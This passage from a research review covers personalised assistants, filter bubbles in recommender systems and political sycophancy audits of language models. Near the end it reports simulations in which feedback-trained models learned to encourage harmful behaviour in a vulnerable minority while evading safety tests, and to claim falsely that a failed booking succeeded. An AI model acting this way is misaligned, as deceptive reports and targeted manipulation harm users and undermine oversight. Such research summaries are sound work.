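To measure over-reliance, the researchers had the assistant suggest unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ideas. Those with a personalised assistant accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. Those whose assistant had a memory accepted about half a plausible suggestion more, on average, but accepting a good idea isn't over-reliance. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison,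 and they ran many tests, so the result could be due to chance.

The results on disclosure depend on how disclosure is measured. Participants in all groups reported deeper and more intimate conversations as the days passed, with no difference due to personalisation. The researchers also counted the pieces of personal information in each person's messages. The count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. If this difference is real, people tell an assistant with a memory more about themselves without realising it. But this analysis was also unplanned, and the difference in the overall averages (3.34 pieces against 3.04) was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

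On the first day, people with a personalised assistant were less inclined to follow its advice than the control group, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant may feel intrusive if it seems to know too much too soon. That can't explain the memory group's reaction, because its assistant had nothing to remember on the first day. Both personalised assistants also had instructions for tailoring their answers, which the control version lacked, and these may have made the advice less appealing. In the questionnaire group, the gap had roughly halved by the fifth day.

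By the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Compared with the control group, people with the questionnaire version were more comfortable asking experts, but people with the memory version were not. The researchers suggest that an assistant working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, while one that brings up yesterday's conversation seems more like a friend and so replaces other people more easily, but the trial didn't test this directly.

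### Longer trials of memory and warmth

Five days may be too short for an attachment to form. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 1,996 British adults talked to an assistant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned 999 of them to an assistant that remembered earlier conversations and the other 997 to one that didn't. They also adjusted the model's internal state to vary how strongly the assistant sought a relationship. At one extreme it was warm, joked and claimed to have feelings, and at the other it was cold and formal.

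Participants noticed the memory. When asked whether the assistant seemed to remember previous conversations, those whose assistant had memory gave an average score of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for those whose assistant did not. The memory did not make the assistant more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it had no effect on participants' emotional or social health. It shifted their view of the assistant slightly from tool towards friend, by 3 points out of 100, and made AI seem slightly more conscious, by 4.5 points.

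Relationship-seeking had much larger effects. The warmer versions moved people 14.5 points towards seeing the assistant as a friend, compared with the colder ones. They also raised the feeling of being understood by 10 points, and sadness at the end of each week's conversations by 6. Kirk and colleagues found that memory improved "some markers of relational health", but they describe its effects as mostly null. The trial therefore provides good evidence that a warm manner increases attachment, but little evidence that remembering the user does.

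Among people whose assistant remembered nothing, those with a warmer version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a colder one. An operator may therefore be able to make users feel known without knowing anything about them, which would help a fraudster who starts without data.

The attachment did not depend on continued enjoyment. In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the advantage shrank to 4 points. Over the same month, sadness at the end of the conversations grew, especially with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person came to like the assistant less while wanting it more. They also point out that developers usually train assistants on people's reactions to single conversations, when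 warmth is most appealing.

Other trials suggest that habit and flattery change people's behaviour even without a stored profile. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and their preferences shifted towards discussing personal issues with AI even when they hadn't chosen to use it that way. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), after three weeks with a sycophantic assistant, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social lives. Most participants who could choose between styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood.

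Memory may matter more when it contains something users couldn't easily say themselves. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a field study of a stress-management chatbot that remembered one group's measurements from a wearable device. About 41% of this group praised the chatbot's memory or its use of their data, and they tended to feel more understood than the control group. They wrote more about their bodies, but used no more words for distress or emotion. People in both groups still wanted the chatbot to remember more of their past conversations.

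### Closeness, disclosure and manipulation

Feeling close to an assistant matters for manipulation only if it makes people trust the assistant more and that trust makes them easier to mislead. In the five-day trial, the assistant openly gave the relationship advice that participants had agreed to discuss, so feeling close to it was not a sign that it had manipulated them.

The evidence for this chain is mixed. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment in which an assistant argued against expert recommendations on everyday decisions. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to be persuaded by it, but neither tailoring its answers nor making it warmer increased persuasion through trust. The neutral, untailored version was the most persuasive. In the eight-week trial, the covert campaign moved people who already trusted the platform by 0.060 standard deviations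 and others by 0.021, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The test with impossible suggestions comes closest of these trials' measures to measuring vulnerability to manipulation, because participants could have rejected those suggestions with a little thought. Personalisation didn't make them less careful. However, people may find advice on savings or a marriage harder to judge than ideas for using a household object, and may have more reason to rely on someone they trust for it.

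Disclosure creates a different risk because the more people tell an assistant, the more its operator knows about them. A campaign or advertiser could later use that information, even if the assistant was honest. Disclosure also threatens people's privacy, whether or not the information helps anyone persuade them. In the four-week trial, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at an average of 68 out of 100 across all versions, well above their ratings for the other signs of attachment.

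Kirk and colleagues also collected data that could show whether memory makes an assistant more influential. Each week, participants talked with the assistant about a moral dilemma, about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and about whether to stay in the study. Half also debated British policy with an assistant that argued for one side, and rated their support for the policy before and after each conversation. The researchers have left the analysis of these tasks for a separate paper.

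## What studies of recommender systems show about filter bubbles

Long trials of assistants are few and recent, but researchers have studied recommender systems for more than a decade. Much of this work responds to *The Filter Bubble*, a 2011 book by the American activist Eli Pariser. Pariser had noticed posts by conservative friends disappearing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on links from liberal friends. He argued that search engines and social networks were giving each user a personal selection of information based on their past behaviour, and that users couldn't see what the software had left out.

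The argument contains three claims that researchers can test separately:

- Software narrows what people see.
- People end up with a narrower selection than they would have chosen for themselves.
- The narrowing changes their views.

Someone who follows only left-wing accounts will have a one-sided feed even if it shows the newest posts first, so a one-sided feed doesn't prove that a recommendation algorithm made it that way. The person may also have held the same views without it.

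### How a small preference could fill a feed

The usual explanation for filter bubbles is a feedback loop. The system shows more of what a user clicked on, the user clicks on more of it, and the system then shows still more.

Suppose a feed contains 100 political posts a week, and a user clicks on 12% of the posts from their own side and 8% of those from the other side. In the first week, the feed has 50 posts from each side. After that, the system divides each week's feed in proportion to the previous week's clicks.

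| Week | Own-side posts shown | Clicks on own side | Clicks on other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 60 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 69 | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 77 | 9.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 97 | 11.7 | 0.2 |

The user's tastes never change. Given an even feed, they would always split their clicks 60 to 40, but by the tenth week posts from their own side fill 97% of the feed. This happens because the system counts clicks without adjusting for how many posts it showed from each side. If it compared click rates instead (12% against 8%), the feed would stay at 60 to 40.

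Some real systems insert a few random posts to find out what else a user might like, which would limit the loop in this example. Random posts may not be enough if people's tastes change too. In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model in which users move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, while creators adjust their style to suit the users who respond well to it. They proved that if every creator has some chance of reaching every user, and neither users nor creators adapt too quickly, everybody almost always ends up in one like-minded group or two opposite ones.

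The proof shows that from almost any starting point, some sequence of recommendations leads to such a grouping, and that the system can never leave it. Since the sequence always has some chance of occurring, it will occur eventually, but this could take a very long time. The minimum chance that the proof guarantees shrinks exponentially as the number of users grows, and the paper does not establish how fast the groups form.

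In the same model, recommending only the closest matches can preserve more variety across the platform. With 100 creators and a system that shows each user only their ten best matches, ten separate groups can persist. But each user would still see only one group's work, so this would not help a person already in a filter bubble.

### Recommenders that gain by changing tastes

In the example with 100 posts, the system exaggerates a preference the user already has. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period might also give users new preferences. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because more content suits them or because people who have them click more predictably, so the system could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

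*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a simulation. The simulated users all started with similar tastes, and the researchers made users with certain other tastes more predictable. They then compared three systems. The first tried only to satisfy users at each step, and the second was trained for long-term engagement. The third was also trained for long-term engagement, but lost points for showing content that users would not have valued with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations.

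The table gives the total value of the content users chose, measured first by their tastes at the time and then by their initial tastes.

| System | By current tastes | By original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies users at each step | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term engagement with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The system trained for long-term engagement did best by the usual measure, but its recommendations had no value when judged by the tastes users had at the start. A company that looked only at engagement would miss this, because users whose tastes have changed appear satisfied. The penalty fixed the problem but reduced engagement by about 30%.

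The simulation shows that a recommender can have this incentive, but not that any real platform's system acts on it. Carroll and colleagues designed the environment so that changing people's tastes would benefit the recommender. They took their rule for how tastes change from an economic theory in which people adopt preferences that are convenient to have. They acknowledge that real users are more complicated, and that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulative influence occurs in practice.

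### How much of the narrowing is the software's doing

Facebook feeds are fairly one-sided. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) is based on the company's own data on active adult users in the United States in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources.

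These figures classify posts by the politics of the person who posted them, not by their content, so a conservative relative's holiday photos count as like-minded content in a conservative user's feed. Political content made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed. People also choose their own friends and pages, so the figures can't show how much of the one-sidedness comes from software.

To find out whether an algorithm narrows what people see, researchers have to compare its feed with one that no algorithm has selected. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment during the 2020 election campaign that gave some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The experiment involved about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). On Facebook, the chronological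 feed contained more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the standard algorithm had been narrowing what people saw. But the chronological feed also contained more posts from untrustworthy sources.

The algorithm seems to have a smaller effect than people's own choices. Reviewing earlier research in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude that personalisation explains some, but not most, of the like-minded content on Facebook. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andrew Guess about the 2020 studies, notes that some conservative users do live in a bubble, but that the algorithm may not be to blame.

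On X, formerly Twitter, the feed algorithm sometimes showed users a wider range of political content than the accounts they had chosen to follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts that several hundred volunteers would see in X's algorithmic feed and the first 100 in its chronological feed, which contained only posts from accounts they followed. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. Among Republicans and independents, they made up 54.2% in the algorithmic feed and 52.4% in the chronological one, so the algorithm slightly narrowed the range.

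The algorithm changed the type of source shown more than the source's political side. It cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3% and showed more posts from political activists, especially those on the user's own side.

### Audits with automated accounts

Researchers who lack a platform's cooperation often use automated accounts, known as sock puppets. They have each account watch or read a particular kind of content, and then they record what the platform recommends. Since the researchers control everything the accounts do, they can trace differences in the recommendations to that behaviour. But because the accounts follow a script, these studies can show only what the platform recommends, not whether a person would watch it or come to believe it.

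Most political audits have studied YouTube, and Liu and colleagues describe the audits' findings as contradictory. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 accounts and concluded that YouTube steered right-wing users towards ideologically extreme videos, although the videos became only slightly more extreme as an account kept following recommendations. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people, and found that a history of extreme videos quickly stops affecting YouTube's recommendations once an account switches to moderate ones.

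Audits of YouTube disagree on the direction of any general slant in its recommendations. One that used real people's accounts found that recommendations leaned towards the centre-right for everybody, while another that used automated accounts found that they leaned left. Slant is hard to measure, and YouTube keeps changing its system, so both findings could have been right at the time.

Viewing records suggest that people's own preferences shape what they watch. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that people often reach political videos through links on other websites rather than through recommendations. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) found that viewers of extremist channels tend to have subscribed to channels that show such content. A recommendation may still have introduced them to those channels.

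YouTube can also personalise its recommendations using what people read elsewhere, because many news sites contain Google's tracking software. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) reports the first results of an audit using 100 accounts, most of which visited 20 news articles a day for five days. Some accounts used the Chrome browser, which allows tracking by default, and others used Brave, which blocks it. With Chrome, the recommended videos became slightly more similar to claims that fact-checkers had rated false, by 0.0134 on a scale that goes up to 1. There was no such increase with Brave.

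These results are preliminary. The increase is tiny, and the paper doesn't yet compare it with the results for the accounts that visited no news sites. A video that debunks a false claim would also score as similar to that claim. The researchers have not yet measured whether the recommendations shifted politically.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

To find out whether a narrow feed changes people's views, researchers have to alter their feeds and then ask them what they think. Nyhan and colleagues did this with 23,377 Facebook users for three months around the 2020 election. Facebook ranked all like-minded sources lower for about half of them. Meta's staff worked on the study, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis, and the company couldn't block publication.

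Like-minded sources made up 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. Sources from the other side filled less than half of the gap, at 27.9% compared with 20.7%, and sources with no clear leaning filled the rest. People also partly resisted the change, in that they were more likely to react to each like-minded post they did see.

The participants' opinions didn't measurably change on any of eight measures, including how extreme their views were, whether they believed false claims, and affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party). The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is strong evidence against a large effect within three months. But on some measures, the study could have missed an effect as small as the 0.034 that Velez and colleagues found in their trial of covert persuasion.

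Guess and colleagues found that people given a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, but showed no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge. A third experiment from the project removed posts that other users had reshared. According to the science news service Scimex, this cut political news in people's feeds by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. People knew less about the news as a result, but were no more or less polarised.

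All three experiments removed or reordered content that people had been seeing for years. Liu and colleagues instead gave people more one-sided recommendations. They built an imitation of YouTube with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next one from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four were on the same side as the video they had just watched, while others always got two from each side. Their four experiments had 8,883 participants in total, and sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

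One-sided recommendations increased the share of like-minded videos that people chose by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. People's own tastes led them to pick like-minded videos only 4 to 5 points more often than if they had chosen at random. Most people seem to have watched largely what was recommended to them.

The participants' opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. Two groups in one of the minimum-wage experiments became slightly more conservative, by 0.03 and 0.05. A fourth experiment tested the idea of a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations grow steadily more extreme. People who watched increasingly extreme videos changed their minds no more than people who watched videos that stayed equally extreme throughout.

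Moderates who had to start with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, so the experiment could detect persuasion. But a 23-minute session can't show what years of viewing would do. The recommendations also depended only on the current video and not on a person's viewing history, so the experiment tested the effect of one-sided recommendations rather than personalised ones.

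### Two experiments on X that found effects

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, varied the amount of hostile political content in people's feeds. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds without the company's help. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts far down some users' feeds. In other users' feeds, it added more flagged posts from the user's own political side.

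*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in November 2025, reports two experiments that changed how many hostile posts people saw. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer afterwards (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The paper equates each change with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects were in opposite directions, as one would expect if they were real. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but this effect did not appear in the survey afterwards.

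The X and Facebook results may differ because the experiments changed different content. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded sources by a third, but uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. On X, flagged posts initially made up about 10.6% of the feed, and the extension removed most of them from view. This suggests that hostility matters more than like-mindedness, although the studies also differed in platform and year. The follow-up survey on X took place the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the effect lasted.

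In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its existing algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.21) on a combined measure of policy priorities and views on current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and their hostility towards the other party did not change.

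People who switched the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, hardly changed their opinions. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm introduces people to accounts that they then follow, and turning it off doesn't make them unfollow those accounts. People who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists, and their chronological feeds came to contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

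This could also explain why the chronological feed had no effect on opinions on Facebook and Instagram, since participants there had been using the algorithm for years. But people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who don't. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other known differences, but acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

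The result is only partly evidence of a filter bubble. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts to Democrats as well as Republicans, so it pushed people in one direction instead of showing each person posts they already agreed with. But the shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, who were already more receptive, though the sample was too small to be sure.

### Why effects on opinion are harder to find

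In all of these studies, changing the software clearly changed what people saw but only occasionally changed what they thought. This is partly because people also watch television and talk to friends, and most posts have nothing to do with politics. A large change in a feed may therefore be a small change in everything a person hears about politics.

The experiments may also underestimate the effect of recommender systems. Three months is short compared with the years people spend on a platform, so the experiments would miss an effect that builds up slowly. Nyhan and colleagues also point out that removing like-minded content might do less than adding it, and the asymmetry on X is consistent with this.

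Another problem is that these experiments change the feeds of individual participants and leave everyone else's alone. If Facebook changed the feeds of all its American users (231 million a month in 2020), their friends would share different posts and politicians would write different ones. An experiment on 23,377 people doesn't change what their friends and politicians post. Those posts also affect the treatment and control groups equally, so comparing the groups doesn't measure their influence. To measure it, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities, not just run longer trials on individuals.

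The experiments are good evidence against quick, strong effects on individuals but weak evidence about slow effects on a society, which may or may not be large. Pariser's best-supported claim is that software changes what people see. Whether it leaves them with a narrower selection than they would choose depends on the platform and the user, and it did not do so for Democrats on X. The clearest shifts in opinion came from hostile posts and from an algorithm with a general slant, neither of which requires a filter bubble.

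### From ranking posts to writing answers

An assistant writes its answers instead of ranking other people's posts, so some of these findings apply to it better than others. The feedback loop can arise in any system that learns from its user's reactions, including an assistant tuned on one person's preference judgements. It may also be harder to limit in an assistant, which can produce an agreeable answer to any question, whereas a feed can only contain posts that somebody has written. Whether assistants do tell people what they already believe is a separate question. The incentive in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues comes from the training goal, so it could equally affect an assistant trained to keep people coming back for months.

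The Facebook study found no changes in opinion, but this is less reassuring about assistants than about feeds. The average person in the study's control group saw 267 items a day and probably scrolled past most of them, whereas a user who asks an assistant a question is likely to read the answer. In the survey experiments, a single conversation moved opinion by several points, while months of altered feeds had no measurable effect. However, politics is rare both in feeds and, as Velez and colleagues found, in conversations with assistants.

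The finding that turning off X's algorithm didn't undo its effects may also be relevant to assistants, because an assistant's memory could act like the list of accounts that someone follows. If personalised answers lead a user to ask about certain topics, the stored notes will reflect those topics and may keep shaping the answers after the company changes the model. This is only an analogy, but a trial could test it by deleting only some users' notes.

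Auditors would also need different methods for assistants. On Facebook, researchers could label a post by the political leaning of whoever shared it. An assistant's answer has no such label, and its wording can change every time. To detect a filter bubble, auditors would have to ask the same questions on behalf of users with different profiles and compare the facts and arguments each user received.

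## Whether assistants tell people what they already believe

Several teams have audited assistants by asking them the same questions on behalf of different users. Others have studied how people react to an assistant that agrees with them, and how training could produce such an assistant. Still others have found that assistants make people's writing more alike, which seems to contradict the fear of filter bubbles.

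### Stating the user's politics

The simplest test is to state the user's politics in the prompt and leave the question unchanged. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, did this with six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the 500 multiple-choice questions on which Democrats and Republicans had disagreed most in surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

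Each model answered every question three times, first with no introduction from the user, then for a user who began "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view", and then for a "conservative Republican". The researchers checked whether each answer was closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans. The ranges in the table cover the six models.

| Introduction | Answers closer to Democrats' |
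|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction moved the models by 28 to 62 percentage points, and the progressive one by 10 to 17. On a finer measure that compares the whole spread of answers, the conservative shift was about eight times as large as the progressive one.

The models already answered mostly as Democrats would, so they had little room to move further left. Even after the shift, conservatives got answers that matched their own side less often (roughly 57% to 86% of the time) than progressives did (85% to 93%). The shift therefore doesn't mean that the models flatter conservatives more.

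Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models treat an unidentified questioner much like a progressive. On the 30 most divisive questions, they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. The models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time when the questioner gave no introduction, 87% when the questioner was a progressive and 19% when the questioner was a conservative. The researchers caution that a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong.

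The size of the shift is less certain than its existence. A model could treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative, and the researchers accept that this probably explains some of the effect. Few people introduce themselves that way, and in ordinary conversation an assistant can present both sides instead of picking one option. But the political content clearly mattered, because introducing the user as a university researcher changed the shares by no more than 5 percentage points.

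The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *GermanPartiesQA* (2024), the user claimed to be a named member of the German parliament, and all the models tested shifted towards the positions of that politician's party and the parties closest to it. Arguments may sway models less than self-descriptions do. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a finding that models pressed with counterarguments kept their original position on up to 95% of topics.

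### Advice on how to vote

Flattery is harder to spot when someone asks which party to support, because a useful answer has to depend on what the person believes. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent five models 36,300 requests from invented voters in the week before Japan's lower-house election of February 2026. Each request gave the voter's gender and region, and most added an opinion on one policy.

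Opposing a constitutional amendment raised the chance that a model would recommend the Japanese Communist Party by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Supporting an amendment raised the chance of a recommendation for the governing Liberal Democratic Party by 50 to 68 points. Gender and other personal details changed the chance of a recommendation by at most 7 points.

Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, describe the American and Japanese results as a similar pattern, but the original studies asked the models for different things. Törnberg and Schimmel asked for the model's own view, which should not depend on who is asking. The Japanese voters asked for a party that suited their opinion, so a good adviser's answers would shift a lot from voter to voter. Mochizuki and Noguchi also write that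 the models favour the ruling party when voters state no opinion, but only three of the five models did so. The other two refused to recommend any party in more than half of those cases.

More troublingly, left-leaning opinions shifted all five models' recommendations towards the Japanese Communist Party, even though at least two other parties were equally left-wing on issues such as the constitution and nuclear power. The effect was weaker for economic issues, where the models recommended a wider range of parties. Miyazaki and Hall attribute the shift towards the Communist Party to its website and newspaper, which AI programs can read freely, whereas major Japanese news organisations block them. The models often cited the party's site, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

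*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a German test, found a different error. The model usually picked the right ideological bloc but often the wrong party within it, and it recommended the far-left party Die Linke to fewer than 2% of respondents. Even so, following its advice would have moved just over half of the respondents to a party closer to their views and about 12% to one further away.

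Some voters suspect that an assistant is flattering them and try to correct for it. The Star's *Voters use AI to pick candidates in upcoming polls* (2026) describes a Japanese man who felt that ChatGPT might be telling him what he wanted to hear. He asked it to advise him as a neutral third party and also went to hear the party leaders speak.

An assistant could also narrow what people see by choosing different sources for different users. Mochizuki and Noguchi looked for this in 3,861 answers from three assistants with web search, and found that a user's political profile made almost no difference to the types of publisher the assistants cited. But the questions were about a given party's position, which gives an assistant little opportunity to flatter the user. The same sources can also support quite different accounts of an issue.

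### What memory adds

Most users never state their politics, but an assistant with a memory may infer them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without information from these conversations. A language model judged whether each answer suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

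The table shows how much more often the models sided with the user when given a memory profile, a short summary of what the conversations revealed about that person.

| Model | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +33% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | +16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | No significant change |

Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when it had the full conversations instead of a summary. But it also became 15% more agreeable after reading artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the user, and Gemini became 9% more agreeable, so some of the increase seems to come simply from having a long text in the prompt. The result for GPT 5.1 shows that memory doesn't have to make an assistant more sycophantic.

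For politics, the students themselves rated how well explanations of political topics reflected their views. Explanations written with their history matched their views better only when the model had inferred those views correctly, and the improvement was about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. These figures are rough because there were so few students, but they show that an assistant can pick up someone's politics from everyday use and reflect them back, at least to some extent.

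### How people respond to agreement

Users can also make their research one-sided through the questions they ask. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 115 people researched a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and wrote a short essay about it. Some used an ordinary search page and others a chatbot. Both tools drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, with roughly equal numbers for and against. People who used the chatbot asked more one-sided questions, even though nobody had personalised it or given it a slant.

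In a second experiment, with 213 people, the researchers gave some chatbots an opinion. A chatbot that shared the user's view made the user's questions even more one-sided. The experiments used early chatbots and each person used one only once, so the experiments can't show whether the habit persists.

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) tested what people think of an assistant that agrees with them. The researchers recruited 1,000 people, representative of the British population, to each discuss one of five proposals, such as higher taxes on the rich, with a version of GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They randomly assigned the assistant to argue for or against the proposal, and to act like an extrovert or an introvert.

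People trusted the assistant more when it shared their opinion. An increase of one standard deviation in agreement was associated with increases of about 0.22 standard deviations in trust, 0.19 in how competent the assistant seemed and 0.16 in satisfaction. Matching the user's personality did not help, and introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extroverts did. In the five-day trial, personalised advice had not made people feel closer to the assistant, so agreement seems to matter more than knowledge of the user.

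Participants also considered the agreeing assistant more persuasive, yet they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. This is partly because someone who already agrees has less reason to change their mind. Some of the difference may also be statistical, because people who give an extreme answer the first time often give a milder one the second time, whatever happens in between. This would look like persuasion by the disagreeing assistant. The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't separate this effect from persuasion.

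People don't always say they want an assistant to agree with them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which people compared political answers from different models and preferred the more neutral ones. But they may judge an answer differently when an assistant is disputing their own opinion.

### How training on approval produces agreement

An assistant can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. Suppose that people comparing two equally good answers choose the one that agrees with them 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model described earlier, this corresponds to a score gap of only 0.2, since sigmoid(0.2) ≈ 0.55. But a system that always picks the higher-scoring answer will pick the agreeing one every time, so a slight preference among raters can make the assistant agree with users consistently. The effect is weaker in practice because developers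 usually limit how far training on these scores can change a model, and they reward other qualities too.

When companies train a model on its users' own ratings, it can learn to please different people in different ways, because the conversation contains clues about the person rating the answer. A model usually has no information about individual paid raters, so it can learn from their ratings only what pleases raters on average.

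In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulations that training a model on user feedback can make it agree more strongly with users' political opinions. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model made by Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by language models. In one test, these users asked political questions whose wording revealed their opinions, and rewarded agreement. The model often agreed with them from the start, and by the end of training it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views.

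In another test, the model acted as a therapist for users with a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the rest appropriate advice.

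Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A model gets 98 thumbs-up if it gives everyone sound advice, two if it encourages everyone, and 100 if it can tell the groups apart and responds to each accordingly. Training on thumbs-up therefore rewards the model for treating the two groups differently.

Ordinary safety tests would probably miss this behaviour. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which may not contain the cues that trigger the harmful answers. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the problem, even when they made up 75% of the data.

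Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better, but not in every test. In one, the assistant tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. The original training had taught the assistant to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

The researchers decided what each kind of simulated user would reward, so the results show what training would do if such users existed, not how many there are. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that a small minority is enough, but real people may reveal their weaknesses less clearly than the simulated users did. The 2% result comes only from the therapy test. Every user in the political test rewarded agreement, so that test doesn't show whether a model would single out a small group of partisans. Larger models from Google's Gemma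 2 family also learned harmful behaviour, but all of these models are now old.

### The opposite finding: people's writing becomes more alike

Studies of writing find that people who use assistants become more alike in what they write, which we would not expect if assistants only reflected their users. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A random 55 could use GPT-4o mini as they liked, and the other 45 had no AI.

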